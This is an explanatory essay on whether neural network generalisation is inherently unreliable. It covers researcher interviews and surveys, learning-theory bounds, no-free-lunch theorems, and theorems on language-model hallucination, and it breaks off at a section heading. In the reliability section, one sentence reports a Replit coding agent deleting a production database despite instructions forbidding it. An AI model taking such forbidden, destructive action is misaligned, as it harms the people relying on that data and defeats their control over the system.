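# Is neural network generalisation inherently unreliable, and does AI need a new paradigm?

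## The dispute and the ideas it rests on

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes mostly from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers feed it many cases with known answers, adjust a large set of numbers inside it until its answers come close to the known ones, and then use it on new cases. Its generalisation is how well it does on those new cases. Image recognisers, spam filters and the language models behind chatbots all work this way, and all sometimes get new cases wrong. Some researchers expect more data and computation to gradually reduce these errors, while others think the field needs a new paradigm, meaning a different set of shared assumptions and methods to guide its ordinary work.

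Three claims carry most of the argument, and each has a strong form.

- **The error claim.** A finite set of examples never fixes the right answer for every case outside it, so anything that learns from examples will sometimes be wrong, whatever its design.
- **The continuity claim.** The core recipe, layers of simple units with an algorithm that adjusts them to reduce error, was in wide use by about 1990 (a network could already read handwritten digits in 1989). Most of what came later is bigger machines, more data and good engineering, so the recipe's weaknesses are still there.
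- **The scale claim.** Performance has risen as models, data and computation have grown, along curves regular enough for researchers to fit formulas to them, and further growth will keep raising it.

### Who holds these views

In *Interview with cvgig* (2022), an anonymous computational neuroscientist explained the sceptical case in everyday terms to Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. The interviewee granted that tools such as AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, had been very successful, but said they "break down in very obvious places" when pushed beyond what they were built for. The interviewee also said that researchers had little understanding of how the tools worked, that each advance took a great deal of effort, and that progress could stop at any of the many steps remaining. For these reasons, the interviewee thought general AI was very unlikely with current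 approaches and more than 50 years away. The interviewee added that the rapid growth of the time might not last, since any curve that eventually levels off also looks exponential at first.

That last point is correct, but it is only a reason not to be confident that there is no ceiling, and isn't evidence that there is one. The interviewee was fairly open about this uncertainty, saying it remained to be seen whether more computing power would fix the problems.

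A few weeks earlier, the machine-learning researcher David Duvenaud had told Gates something very different. *Interview with David Duvenaud* records that he expected expensive systems to do reasonably well against humans in some intellectual work, such as a lawyer's, in perhaps five or ten years. Within 50 years, he expected at least some AI to be "more reliable and useful than the average human worker". Duvenaud is a fair representative of the scale claim, though he based his forecast more on economics (a huge incentive to drive down the cost of computation) than on any fitted curve. The two researchers also used different standards, since the neuroscientist compared AI systems with what they would have to do outside their box, while Duvenaud compared them with human workers, who are "messy, and unreliable" themselves.

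On the error claim, Banerjee and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models will always hallucinate, or produce some plausible false statements, and that people need to "live with them". Suzuki, He and colleagues quote that phrase in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) to dispute its practical importance. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, tells the history behind the continuity claim on the podcast *Machine Learning*. He describes a burst of progress in the mid-1980s, when the training algorithm came into widespread use, and a revival in 2012, with graphics chips as the right hardware. This history doesn't by itself imply that more of the same will fall short, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus believes it will, and he rejects outright the notion that "scale is all you need".

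Gates interviewed 97 researchers in February and March 2022. Of these, 92 were selected at random from submissions to two leading machine-learning conferences, and five were recommended by others. According to the project's summary, *Interviews*, 75% said at some point in the interview that humanity would eventually achieve advanced AI. Of that group, 32% expected it within 50 years and 40% in 50 to 200 years. Another 22% of the sample thought it would never happen, most often because they couldn't see current progress leading to it. The two transcripts above are not a cross-section of the sample, because both come from the first eleven that Gates released, and five of those eleven were people Gates had picked individually for their opinions about safety, according to *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022).

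In a March 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a professional body, 76% of the 475 researchers surveyed thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce general intelligence. The think tank Brookings notes that the report listed difficulty generalising beyond the training data among the limitations of current models.

Both numbers are easy to overinterpret. Gates asked whether general systems would ever arrive "regardless of how we get there", so people could answer yes without endorsing scale. Both surveys were also about general intelligence, and a system could fall well short of that and still be very dependable at its job, as a good spam filter is.

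### How a network learns from examples

A small spam filter illustrates the procedure. Suppose the filter checks whether a message contains the word "free" and whether the sender is a stranger, recording 1 for yes and 0 for no. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to get *z*, and converts *z* into a probability of spam with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). With both weights at zero, every message gets a probability of 0.5, so the filter cannot distinguish spam from other messages.

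Training changes the weights. It needs a loss, a number that is large when the filter gives the right answer a low probability. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of that probability. Take a spam message from a stranger with the word "free" in it. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69. Calculus then gives the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. For this message it is −0.5 for both weights, so raising either of them lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves every weight a step in the helpful direction:

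new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

With a step size of 1 (too large for real use, but it keeps the arithmetic short), both weights go from 0 to 0.5. The probability of spam rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. After repeated updates on thousands of labelled messages, the weights settle at values that fit most of the messages.

A network puts further units between the inputs and the answer. Each computes its own weighted sum, bends it with a simple curve and passes it on, which lets the network pick up combinations, such as "free" being suspicious only when it comes from a stranger. The difficulty is that a weight near the input affects the loss only through everything downstream of it. Backpropagation, the algorithm in Hinton's history, handles this with the chain rule of calculus. If a weight *w* feeds a unit *h*, which feeds the output probability *p*, then the gradient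 of the loss *L* is

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂p × ∂p/∂h × ∂h/∂w

The program computes these factors backwards from the output and reuses earlier results, so it gets the gradient for every weight in a single pass. Without this reuse, nobody could train a network with billions of weights.

Language models apply the same methods to predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Lin (2026) outlines the process in *Six misconceptions about large language models*. In pretraining, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training lowers the loss on the tokens that actually follow. Developers then fine-tune the model on instructions and human preferences, which changes the same weights again. The weights stay fixed while the model is in use, so the model itself doesn't learn from its conversations.

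### Training error, test error and the assumption between them

Training error is the share of training examples that the finished filter gets wrong. It is a poor guide on its own, because a program that only stored every training message with its label would have a training error of zero but be useless on new mail. Researchers therefore keep some labelled messages out of training and measure the share of those that the filter gets wrong, which is the test error.

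Going from a test set to future mail takes an assumption. The distribution, *D*, is the pattern of how often each kind of message turns up. The standard assumption is that every training case and every test case is an independent draw from the same *D*. The quantity that matters is then the chance of a mistake on the next draw,

error(f) = P(f(x) ≠ y), with (x, y) drawn from D

where *f* is the filter, *x* a message and *y* its true label. The test set estimates this with known precision. If the filter gets 20 of 1,000 test messages wrong, the estimate is 2%, with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. The classic formal guarantees about learning start from the same assumption.

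Real mail violates both parts of this assumption. Spammers reword their messages to get past filters, so next year's distribution differs from last year's, which is called distribution shift. Emails also aren't independent, because one spam campaign sends out thousands of near-copies. If some land in the training set and others in the test set, the test error will be misleadingly low. The neuroscientist's complaint about tools outside their box is about distribution shift, so measuring test error inside the box can't answer it.

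### What "unreliable" can mean

People who call neural networks unreliable may mean different faults. The mildest is a nonzero error rate. Others are results that vary between attempts, failures that nobody can predict, and failures that do serious damage. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) separates these faults for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. Its four dimensions of reliability are consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and they come from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical engineering.

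An error rate isn't enough because it doesn't measure consistency. Suppose one agent solves the same eight tasks out of ten on every attempt, and another has an 80% chance of solving each task on each attempt. Their average scores are identical, but a user can learn to work around the two tasks the first agent always fails. Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by giving each task the score (2p − 1)², where *p* is the share of repeated attempts that succeed, and averaging over tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second about 0.36.

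Some of this variation comes from how language models produce text. As Lin explains, the model has learned a probability distribution over continuations, and the user gets one sample from it. Developers can reduce the randomness by always taking the most likely token, but even then rounding and server load can change the result.

Robustness is the ability to keep performing when conditions change, for instance when a tool times out or a user writes "end my plan" where the test had "cancel my subscription". Predictability depends on the confidence a system gives its answers. The system is well calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence. It also needs to discriminate, giving higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. A filter that gave every message 98% confidence and was right on 98% of them would be perfectly calibrated,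 but its confidence would not help anyone find the 2% it got wrong.

Safety, in the narrow sense that Rabanser and colleagues use, is about the size of the harm:

safety = 1 − (probability of a violation × average severity of a violation)

A spam filter's error rate counts a stray advertisement in the inbox and a hospital letter in the junk folder as one error each. Agents can make more serious mistakes. A coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide the danger of a system that behaves well 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1%.

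They then measured 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks covering general-assistant and customer-service tasks. Accuracy rose a good deal, but overall reliability rose only a little. Calibration improved noticeably and the newest models broke far fewer rules, while consistency stayed low. The researchers acknowledge that two benchmarks are a narrow base, but the results are enough to show that the faults don't all shrink together.

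Rabanser and colleagues also call the four dimensions independent of raw capability, which seems slightly too strong. By their formula, an agent that succeeds 99% of the time must score at least 0.96 on consistency of outcome, so near-perfect accuracy would produce high consistency. The distinction between accuracy and consistency still matters because agents are not near that level of accuracy on many hard tasks.

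### Faults of learning and faults of networks

Any learner would make some of the spam filter's errors. If two people get the same newsletter, and one wants it while the other reports it as spam, no rule that uses only the text can suit both. Or suppose that every spam message in the training set contained "free" and also came from a stranger. Neither a person nor a machine could tell from those messages alone which of the two matters. The choice depends on the learner's inductive bias, which is whatever makes it favour one rule over another that fits the data equally well.

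Other errors look specific to present networks. The neuroscientist repeatedly raised adversarial examples, images that someone has altered to make a network give a very strange answer. Human vision doesn't respond to the alterations in that way, so the weakness isn't inherent to all learning, and a better method might remove it. A rough way to sort errors is to ask whether a different learner with the same data would have made them too.

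By that test, the most sweeping impossibility result gives no support to a new paradigm. Suzuki and colleagues, building on a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues, define a language model as any computable procedure that turns one string of text into another, and say it hallucinates when its output is not an acceptable answer. They prove that for some assignment of acceptable answers to inputs, every such procedure hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. This holds for any architecture, training method or data, so any successor to neural networks that runs on a computer would have the same limit.

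### How the claims fit together

The error claim and the scale claim can both be true. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, with enough good data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of a hallucination can be made as close to zero as one likes. This is consistent with their other theorem because a system can fail on infinitely many inputs that, taken together, rarely come up. For example, suppose the possible inputs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and input *n* comes up with probability 1/2ⁿ. A system that fails on every input after the twentieth fails on infinitely many inputs, but a user sees a failure only about once in a million tries.

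Suzuki and colleagues' positive result assumes some prior knowledge of how long inputs tend to be. It also leaves aside cases where the training data and the real world differ in distribution, which cause much of the practical trouble. They conclude that when hallucinations are a practical problem, the fault is in the data or the algorithm. A sceptic could accept this and still argue that the algorithm needs replacing.

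The continuity claim is just as compatible with the scale claim. According to Hinton, an algorithm from the 1980s beat the best computer-vision methods in 2012 once the hardware suited it. The algorithm had lacked computing power, so its age in 1995 or 2005 was a poor indicator of what it could do. A field could also change its methods every few years and still produce systems that fail without warning.

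The scale claim doesn't settle the question of reliability either, because average scores can rise while consistency stays the same. Even if networks will always make some errors, this shows that AI needs a new paradigm only if the remaining errors are bad enough to matter in use and some other method would make fewer or less harmful ones. Both conditions are empirical, and testing the second requires an actual rival method to compare with neural networks.

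## What learning theory guarantees, and what it cannot

The error claim is much older than computers. In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, asked why anyone should expect the next loaf of bread to be nourishing just because earlier loaves were. Logic alone can't justify the expectation, since nature could change without contradiction and a similar-looking loaf could have a different effect. Experience can't justify it either, because any argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past, and using one to defend that assumption would be "going in a circle".

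Hume accepted that people draw such conclusions all the time, and thought only a fool or a madman would stop. Henderson explains in *The Problem of Induction* that Hume attributed these conclusions to custom. Someone who has often felt heat from a flame comes to expect it from the next flame, without any argument. Henderson also describes a possible way round the problem, which is to prove only that the next loaf of bread will very probably nourish us.

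Learning theory offers proofs of roughly that form. Each one assumes a link between the cases a learner has seen and the cases it will meet, so the proofs don't refute Hume. Given that assumption, they show how many examples are enough to keep error below a chosen level.

### Probably approximately correct

Leslie Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984) illustrates the idea with an urn that holds a very large number of marbles of *S* different types. No random sample is certain to include every type, because one type may be extremely rare. Valiant set an easier goal, a better than 99% chance of drawing types that together make up all but 1% of the marbles. His formula shows that 2*h*(*S* + ln *h*) draws are enough, with *h* = 100. For ten types, that is about 2,900 draws, whatever the proportions in the urn.

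Valiant's definition of learning makes the same two allowances. The learner's rule may be wrong on a small share of cases, and there is a small chance that an unlucky sample produces a worse rule. Researchers now call this "probably approximately correct" learning.

The simplest guarantee of this kind applies when the learner picks from a finite list of rules, one of which is exactly right. Suppose a spam filter has 20 on/off settings, so there are 2²⁰ possible filters, a little over a million. Call this set of hypotheses *H* and its size |*H*|. Training means collecting *m* labelled messages and choosing any filter that classifies all of them correctly.

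The danger is that a bad filter passes by luck. Take one that is wrong on more than a share ε of all mail. It gets a random message right with a probability below 1 − ε, and *m* independent messages right with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are no more than |*H*| bad filters, so the chance that any of them passes is at most |*H*| × e^(−εm). To keep this chance below a small number δ, it is enough to have

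m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With |*H*| = 2²⁰ and δ = 0.01, the numerator is 13.86 + 4.61 = 18.47. About 1,850 messages are enough for an error of at most 1%, and about 18,500 for an error of at most 0.1%. For an error of zero, the formula divides by zero, so no finite number of messages is enough.

Suppose two of the filters differ only on a type of message that makes up one in a million. A sample of 18,500 messages will contain none of that type about 98% of the time, and then the data gives no way to tell the two filters apart. A bigger sample would probably include this type, but it could still miss a rarer one.

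The formula also shows that cutting the error tenfold takes ten times as many examples. At the 1% error level, doubling the number of filters takes only 69 more examples, and raising the confidence from 99% to 99.99% takes about 460 more. These numbers are for the worst case, so an actual learner may need fewer.

Two conditions have to hold. The first is the usual assumption that the data are drawn independently from a single distribution, which is Hume's supposition in mathematical form. The second is that one of the filters on the list is exactly right.

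Valiant also required the learner to finish in a feasible amount of time, which creates a separate limit. A good cipher is easy to compute for anyone who has the key, but nobody can feasibly work it out from examples of its output. If good ciphers exist, some rules are easy to compute but take too long to learn, however many examples are available.

### Identical inputs with different right answers

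Sometimes no filter can be right about every email. For example, some recipients may want a newsletter that others report as spam. Suppose this newsletter makes up 10% of all mail, 30% of its recipients report it, and a perfect rule exists for everything else. A filter that sees only the text does best by letting the newsletter through, which is wrong 30% of the time. Its overall error is then 3%, and no learning method can get below that using the text alone.

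Statisticians call this minimum the Bayes error. For a yes/no task it is

Bayes error = average over inputs x of min(p(x), 1 − p(x))

where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the right answer for input *x* is yes. The usual theory of classification allows for such cases by letting the label be random even when the input is fixed, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain. They point out that a learner then still has something to estimate about inputs it has already seen.

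Collecting more copies of the newsletter would only make the 30% figure more precise. But extra information about each message could reduce the error. A record of whether the recipient had opened earlier issues, for example, might let the filter separate most of the people who want the newsletter from those who don't. The Bayes error therefore depends on the task and on the information available to the learner. It is the same for every kind of learner, so a person sorting this mail from the text alone would also be wrong at least 3% of the time.

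When no filter on the list is perfect, a weaker guarantee still holds. With probability at least 1 − δ, every filter on the list satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

The 1,850 messages that were enough for a 1% error now guarantee only that the true error is within about 7 percentage points of the training error. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 1 point takes about 92,000 messages.

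### The no-free-lunch theorems

Both guarantees depend on a list of hypotheses that someone drew up in advance. In the 1990s David Wolpert proved that every learner needs some such starting assumption, at least if every possible world counts equally. An example with four messages shows why.

Suppose the only things that matter about a message are whether it contains the word "free" and whether it comes from a stranger. That makes four possible messages. The training data contain two of them: a message with "free" from a stranger, which is spam, and a message without "free" from a known sender, which is fine. Four rules fit these data, and they disagree about the two unseen messages. The last column of the table shows how many of those two messages a filter that looks only for "free" gets right under each rule.

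| True rule: a message is spam if it | "Free", known sender | No "free", stranger | Right guesses out of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| contains "free" | spam | fine | 2 |
| comes from a stranger | fine | spam | 0 |
| has both features | fine | fine | 1 |
| has either feature | spam | spam | 1 |

The average is one right guess out of two. Any other pair of guesses would only rearrange the last column, because each unseen message is spam under two of the rules and fine under the other two. The two training messages could also be labelled in four ways, and for each of these there are four ways to label the two unseen messages, which makes 16 labellings. The same argument works within each group of four, so every learner gets exactly half of the unseen messages right when averaged over all 16.

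Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares two hypothetical scientists who each test several learning methods on held-back data. One keeps the method that did best, a standard procedure called cross-validation, while the other keeps the method that did worst. The theorems imply that the two scientists do equally well when their results are averaged over all possible problems.

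Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that the uniform average assumes its conclusion. Counting all labellings equally treats each unseen label as a fair coin toss, no matter what the learner has seen so far. There is then nothing to learn, so all learners do equally badly.

Wolpert uses the uniform average as a mathematical tool, and says the theorems were never an argument that the world is uniform. He adds that the real world's non-uniformity doesn't by itself favour any particular algorithm. An algorithm's performance depends on how well its inductive bias matches the problems it is applied to. He is right, since a very regular world could still have regularities that a given learner handles badly. But the popular reading of the theorems, that all learning algorithms are equally good, depends on the uniform average, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald are right that nobody has given a good reason to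 believe in it.

A weaker result holds without any averaging. For any program that predicts the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s, we can build a sequence by always writing the opposite of its prediction. The program is wrong every time, but the sequence follows a definite rule, so a second program can compute it and predict every digit. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used an argument of this kind to conclude that there is no cleverest learning machine. Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, proves stronger versions. For instance, if success means eventually predicting every further digit correctly, then any method succeeds on only a countable infinity of sequences and fails on an uncountable infinity, which is larger. These results compare *possible* sequences, though, so we can't infer from them how often the bad ones come up in practice.

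### Where the head start comes from

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the weaker result, but reply that most standard learning methods use both data and a model supplied by the user. The model, such as the list of filters with 20 settings, expresses what the user assumes about the problem. It is reasonable to demand that a method do as well as possible relative to that model, and learning theory can separate good methods from bad ones by this standard. For example, it provides a guarantee for picking the filter with the fewest training errors, but not for picking the one with the most.

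This explains how the no-free-lunch theorems and the positive guarantees can both be true, but much still depends on the choice of model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that a model's assumptions also need a justification, which will rest on further assumptions, so an endless regress may simply replace Hume's circle.

Whether the assumptions built into neural networks are good ones is partly an empirical question. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) approaches it through compression. The Kolmogorov complexity of data is the length of the shortest program that outputs them. Random data almost never have a short program. The chance that a random string has one at least 20 bits shorter than itself is at most about one in 500,000. The uniform average in Wolpert's theorem is therefore almost entirely an average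 over incompressible data.

Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets far more than random labels could be compressed. They then arranged tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays and web page clicks, as images and trained convolutional networks on them. Convolutional networks are designed for vision, and these tables have no spatial structure, but the networks still learned from them, and compression-based bounds accounted for most of their accuracy. They also found that GPT-3, a 2020 language model, gave much higher probabilities to simple number sequences than to complex ones, and that language models with random, untrained weights had a similar bias.

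Wolpert had objected that earlier arguments from simplicity just assume a particular distribution over problems. Logically, the objection applies here too, since nobody can prove that the next dataset will be compressible. Still, Goldblum and colleagues measured datasets that people actually use, which seems a much better guide to practice than an average over every labelling. They also note that a network whose bias suits a task can still fail on adversarial examples or when conditions change, which is a separate problem.

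### Why classical bounds said little about large networks

The calculation gives useful guarantees for a million filters but not for a large network. One image-recognition network in the experiments described below has 1,649,402 adjustable weights. If each weight takes 32 bits, there are about 2^(53 million) possible networks. With 50,000 training images, the first formula then guarantees only that the error is at most about 730, which is no help because an error of 1 already means being wrong every time.

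Theorists had subtler ways to measure a set of rules than counting them. The VC dimension of a set of rules is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Rademacher complexity measures how well the rules can fit random labels on the data at hand. Both give good guarantees when the set of rules is too inflexible to fit noise.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that large networks are not inflexible in this sense. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with a random one, then trained a network with 1.6 million weights in the usual way. The network fitted all the random training labels but classified only 9.78% of the test pictures correctly, about what guessing would achieve. With the true labels, it also reached 100% accuracy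 in training, and its test accuracy was between about 86% and 89%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of roughly a million random labels.

This was a serious problem for the classical bounds. A bound that depends only on the type of network, the number of examples and the training error must have the same value for both CIFAR-10 runs, because all three are the same. The random-label run has 90% test error, so the bound can't guarantee anything better for the real-label run. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that proving convergence may reveal nothing about generalisation either, because the training procedure also works on random labels.

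Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the good results depended on the standard precautions against overfitting (learning chance details of the training set). Turning off two of them, random cropping of the pictures and a penalty on large weights, lowered test accuracy only from 89.05% to 85.75%, so most of the generalisation did not depend on them.

These results showed that the theory of the time couldn't explain why the network did well. They aren't evidence that networks generalise badly, since the network did well whenever there was something to learn.

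### How inductive bias accounts for it

The two runs had the same set of possible networks but ended with very different ones. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the solution is to look at the network that training actually finds, using a kind of bound that is itself decades old. Before seeing the data, give every hypothesis *h* a weight *P*(*h*), with larger weights for simpler hypotheses and a total of one. The weaker guarantee then becomes

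true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

The formula no longer depends on how many networks were possible. A network that compresses into a small file has a large weight, so it gets a good guarantee. One that has memorised thousands of random labels won't compress this way, so the formula gives it no useful guarantee.

With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures, guaranteeing at 95% confidence that a network's error is within 10 percentage points of its training error requires compressing the network to only about 1,400 bits, not counting anything the designers fixed before training. Even so, Wilson reports that Lotfi and colleagues used compression-based bounds in 2022 to limit the error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6% on CIFAR-10, with at least 95% probability. This guarantee applies to a real network and is a big improvement on 730. But it only limits the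 *average* error on pictures from the same distribution, so it would be of little use to someone who needed to know which pictures the network will get wrong.

Wilson's name for the general idea is a soft inductive bias, meaning that the learner can represent almost anything but prefers simple solutions. A polynomial makes a good example. Suppose the learner fits a curve with terms up to *x*¹⁵⁰, and training minimises

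loss = misfit to the data + Σ γʲwⱼ²

where *wⱼ* is the coefficient of *xʲ* and γ is greater than 1, so that higher powers cost more. If the data lie on a straight line, the learner finds the line. If they are pure noise, it uses the higher powers and fits the noise exactly. It behaves much as the image network did, and nobody finds polynomials mysterious. Wilson also reports the same pattern, a perfect fit to partly random labels with reasonable accuracy on new pictures, in a Gaussian process, a statistical method that isn't a neural network.

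So the number of weights is a poor guide to how well a model will generalise. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (2020) argues that generalisation depends on both the range of datasets a model can fit and the prior probability it gives to each. Bigger networks can be more strongly biased towards simple solutions than smaller ones. Zhang and colleagues had suggested that the bias towards simplicity might come from gradient descent. Wilson thinks gradient descent is a minor factor, citing experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they fit the training data, and the resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained in the usual way. Wilson acknowledges that it is still unclear why larger networks favour simplicity.

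Good generalisation from a huge, flexible model follows from principles that also apply to other methods, so it is not a lucky accident that could end at any time. This slightly weakens the case for a new paradigm. But the explanation is incomplete, and it accounts for success on familiar kinds of data much better than failure on unfamiliar ones.

### The same limits for people

Hume was writing about people, and Valiant hoped to explain human learning as well as build machines that learn. The two scientists in Wolpert's example count as learning algorithms, because each uses a fixed rule to draw a conclusion from data.

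Sterkenburg and Grünwald would resist extending the theorems to people in general. The theorems cover formal rules that fix a conclusion for every set of data, and everyday or even scientific reasoning may not follow any such rule. This is a fair point about the theorems, but someone who sorts the four messages by instinct still faces the same four possible rules, and any pair of guesses is still right half the time on average across them. People usually do better because they know things that the two training messages don't contain, for example that strangers send a lot of spam. A machine could also have this extra information or better inductive bias.

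The claim that networks will "sometimes be wrong" is therefore true in the sense that no learner, human or artificial, can guarantee perfection on every problem, though one may get everything right on a particular problem. Every design shares this limit, so it is no reason to prefer one design to another. The same is true of the limit in Suzuki and colleagues' theorem about hallucination.

The theorems also don't set an error rate for real networks. The 50% in the no-free-lunch theorem is an average over labellings, most of which never come up in practice, and the 1% and 0.1% in the spam example were targets chosen in advance. The Bayes error is a lower limit on a real network's error, but it differs from task to task and may be close to zero. The gap between a network's error and that limit depends on its training data and on how well its inductive bias fits the task, so people have to test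 the network to find out how well it performs.

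## Limits on the accuracy of language models

Guarantees for classifiers, such as spam filters, don't apply directly to language models, because language models write text rather than sort it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) connect the two tasks in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They begin with a small experiment in which they asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source language model, for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

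A model that wrote only true dates would have to favour each one over the 364 false alternatives, so it could also tell true dates from false ones. Kalai and colleagues therefore study this second task, because learning theory already explains errors in it. They prove that a model that does it badly will also write falsehoods, unless its probabilities match its training data poorly.

### Using a language model as a classifier

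Plausible statements of some kind, such as those that give a person's birthday, can be divided into a set *V* of valid statements and a set *E* of errors, with sizes |*V*| and |*E*|. A pretrained model produces each statement with some probability, and its error rate, err, is the total probability of the statements in *E*. Kalai and colleagues generously assume that the training data contain no errors.

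The same probabilities can serve as a classifier, which accepts a statement if its probability is above 1/|*E*| and rejects it otherwise. To test the classifier, draw half of the test statements from the training distribution, so that they are all valid, and pick the other half evenly from *E*. The share that it gets wrong is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". The result is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

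The factor of 2 is easiest to see when the classifier accepts a false statement. It does so only if the model produces that statement with a probability above 1/|*E*|, while the statement makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test. Each accepted falsehood therefore adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Rejecting valid statements also leads to false output, but less directly. Suppose the rejected valid statements make up 20% of the training distribution, and so 10% of the test. A model whose probabilities match the data overall will then produce rejected statements about 20% of the time. At most |*V*| of these statements are valid, and the model gives each a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so they make up at most |*V*|/|*E*| of all its output. The rest of the 20% must be false.

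The last term, δ, allows for models whose probabilities don't match the data overall. It is the difference between the share of the training distribution that the classifier accepts and the share of the model's own output that it accepts. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model gave the accepted statements too little probability in total, scaling up all their probabilities by the same factor would reduce the loss, and gradient descent should already have made such a simple improvement. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, a 2023 model, which show that it was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

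### Birthdays that appear only once

When a model answers questions instead of producing free-standing statements, |*V*| and |*E*| count the valid and false answers to one question. Suppose a model's training data doesn't include a certain person's birthday, and the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability. That probability, 1/365, is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. It classifies all the false dates correctly and the true one incorrectly, which makes err_iiv one half. With δ at zero, the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The model's error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%, so the bound is very tight here.

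Suppose 80% of birthday questions are about people whose dates the model has learned, and 20% are about people who never appeared in training. Then err_iiv is 10%, the bound is 19.7% and the actual error rate is 19.9%.

Researchers can estimate how often questions will come up about people who are missing from the training data, even though nobody can list those people. If one training statement is removed at random, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else in the data is the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once. The next statement from the same source has about the same chance of containing a fact that isn't in the data. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are the only mention of that birthday, a calibrated model will get at least about 20% of birthday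 questions wrong.

This 20% is a share of training statements, not of people. If 80 statements cover ten celebrities and another 20 each cover a different obscure person, the single-occurrence rate is 20%, even though two-thirds of the people appear only once. The number of facts that appear once only indicates how many other facts are missing from the training data. The model won't necessarily get the facts that appear once wrong, because it may have memorised them.

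The full theorem subtracts a little more, for sampling error and because "I don't know" also counts as a valid answer. With 100 million training examples, a 20% single-occurrence rate and δ at zero, the error rate is at least 18% with 99% probability. Kalai and colleagues also describe a simple calibrated method whose error rate is at most about 20.1%, so the bound could not be much higher.

The 20% is illustrative and wasn't measured on any real training set. But the proof doesn't depend on transformers or on predicting one word at a time, so a new design that fitted the same data equally well would face the same limit.

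### Errors that a better model would avoid

A high err_iiv can result from a model that is poorly suited to the task, as well as from missing facts. Trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicted each word from the previous two. To continue "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", a trigram model uses only the words "out of". If both sentences are equally common and the model has to choose between "her mind" and "his mind", it is wrong at least half the time. More data would not help, but a model that uses the whole sentence can distinguish the two cases.

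Counting letters is a more recent example. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. The two models probably had similar training data, so V3's errors seem to come from a poor model more than from a gap in the data.

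*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports errors that occur even when a model has learned the relevant facts. The researchers wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled one of them out. They also asked the models about such facts separately. Across 2,925 questions and eight setups of models from four companies, all without web search, error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Models made many of the wrong choices despite having answered the separate questions correctly.

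Hu and colleagues found the same problem in everyday choices. When someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, which would leave the car at home. The researchers attribute this to the frequent association of short distances with walking in the training data. On 500 forced choices of this kind, Gemini was wrong 3.6% of the time and DeepSeek 36.4%. The questions were designed to mislead models, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. The gap between models suggests that better training or design can remove many of these errors, though not errors about a birthday that appears nowhere in the training data.

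### Models that escape the bound

A model that always answers "I don't know" and a model that only repeats statements from error-free training data both never state a falsehood. The bound allows this because δ is large for both models. In the birthday example, the model that repeats its data assigns no probability to the 20% of statements it has never seen, so δ is about 20% and the bound falls to roughly zero.

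Neither model would be very useful, but there are better ones in between. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that answers questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. Because this program never hallucinates, they conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. Later training could teach a model to answer when it has learned the fact and to abstain otherwise. This would make the model less calibrated in the sense of δ, because it would abstain far more often than the people who wrote its training text.

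### How grading rewards guessing

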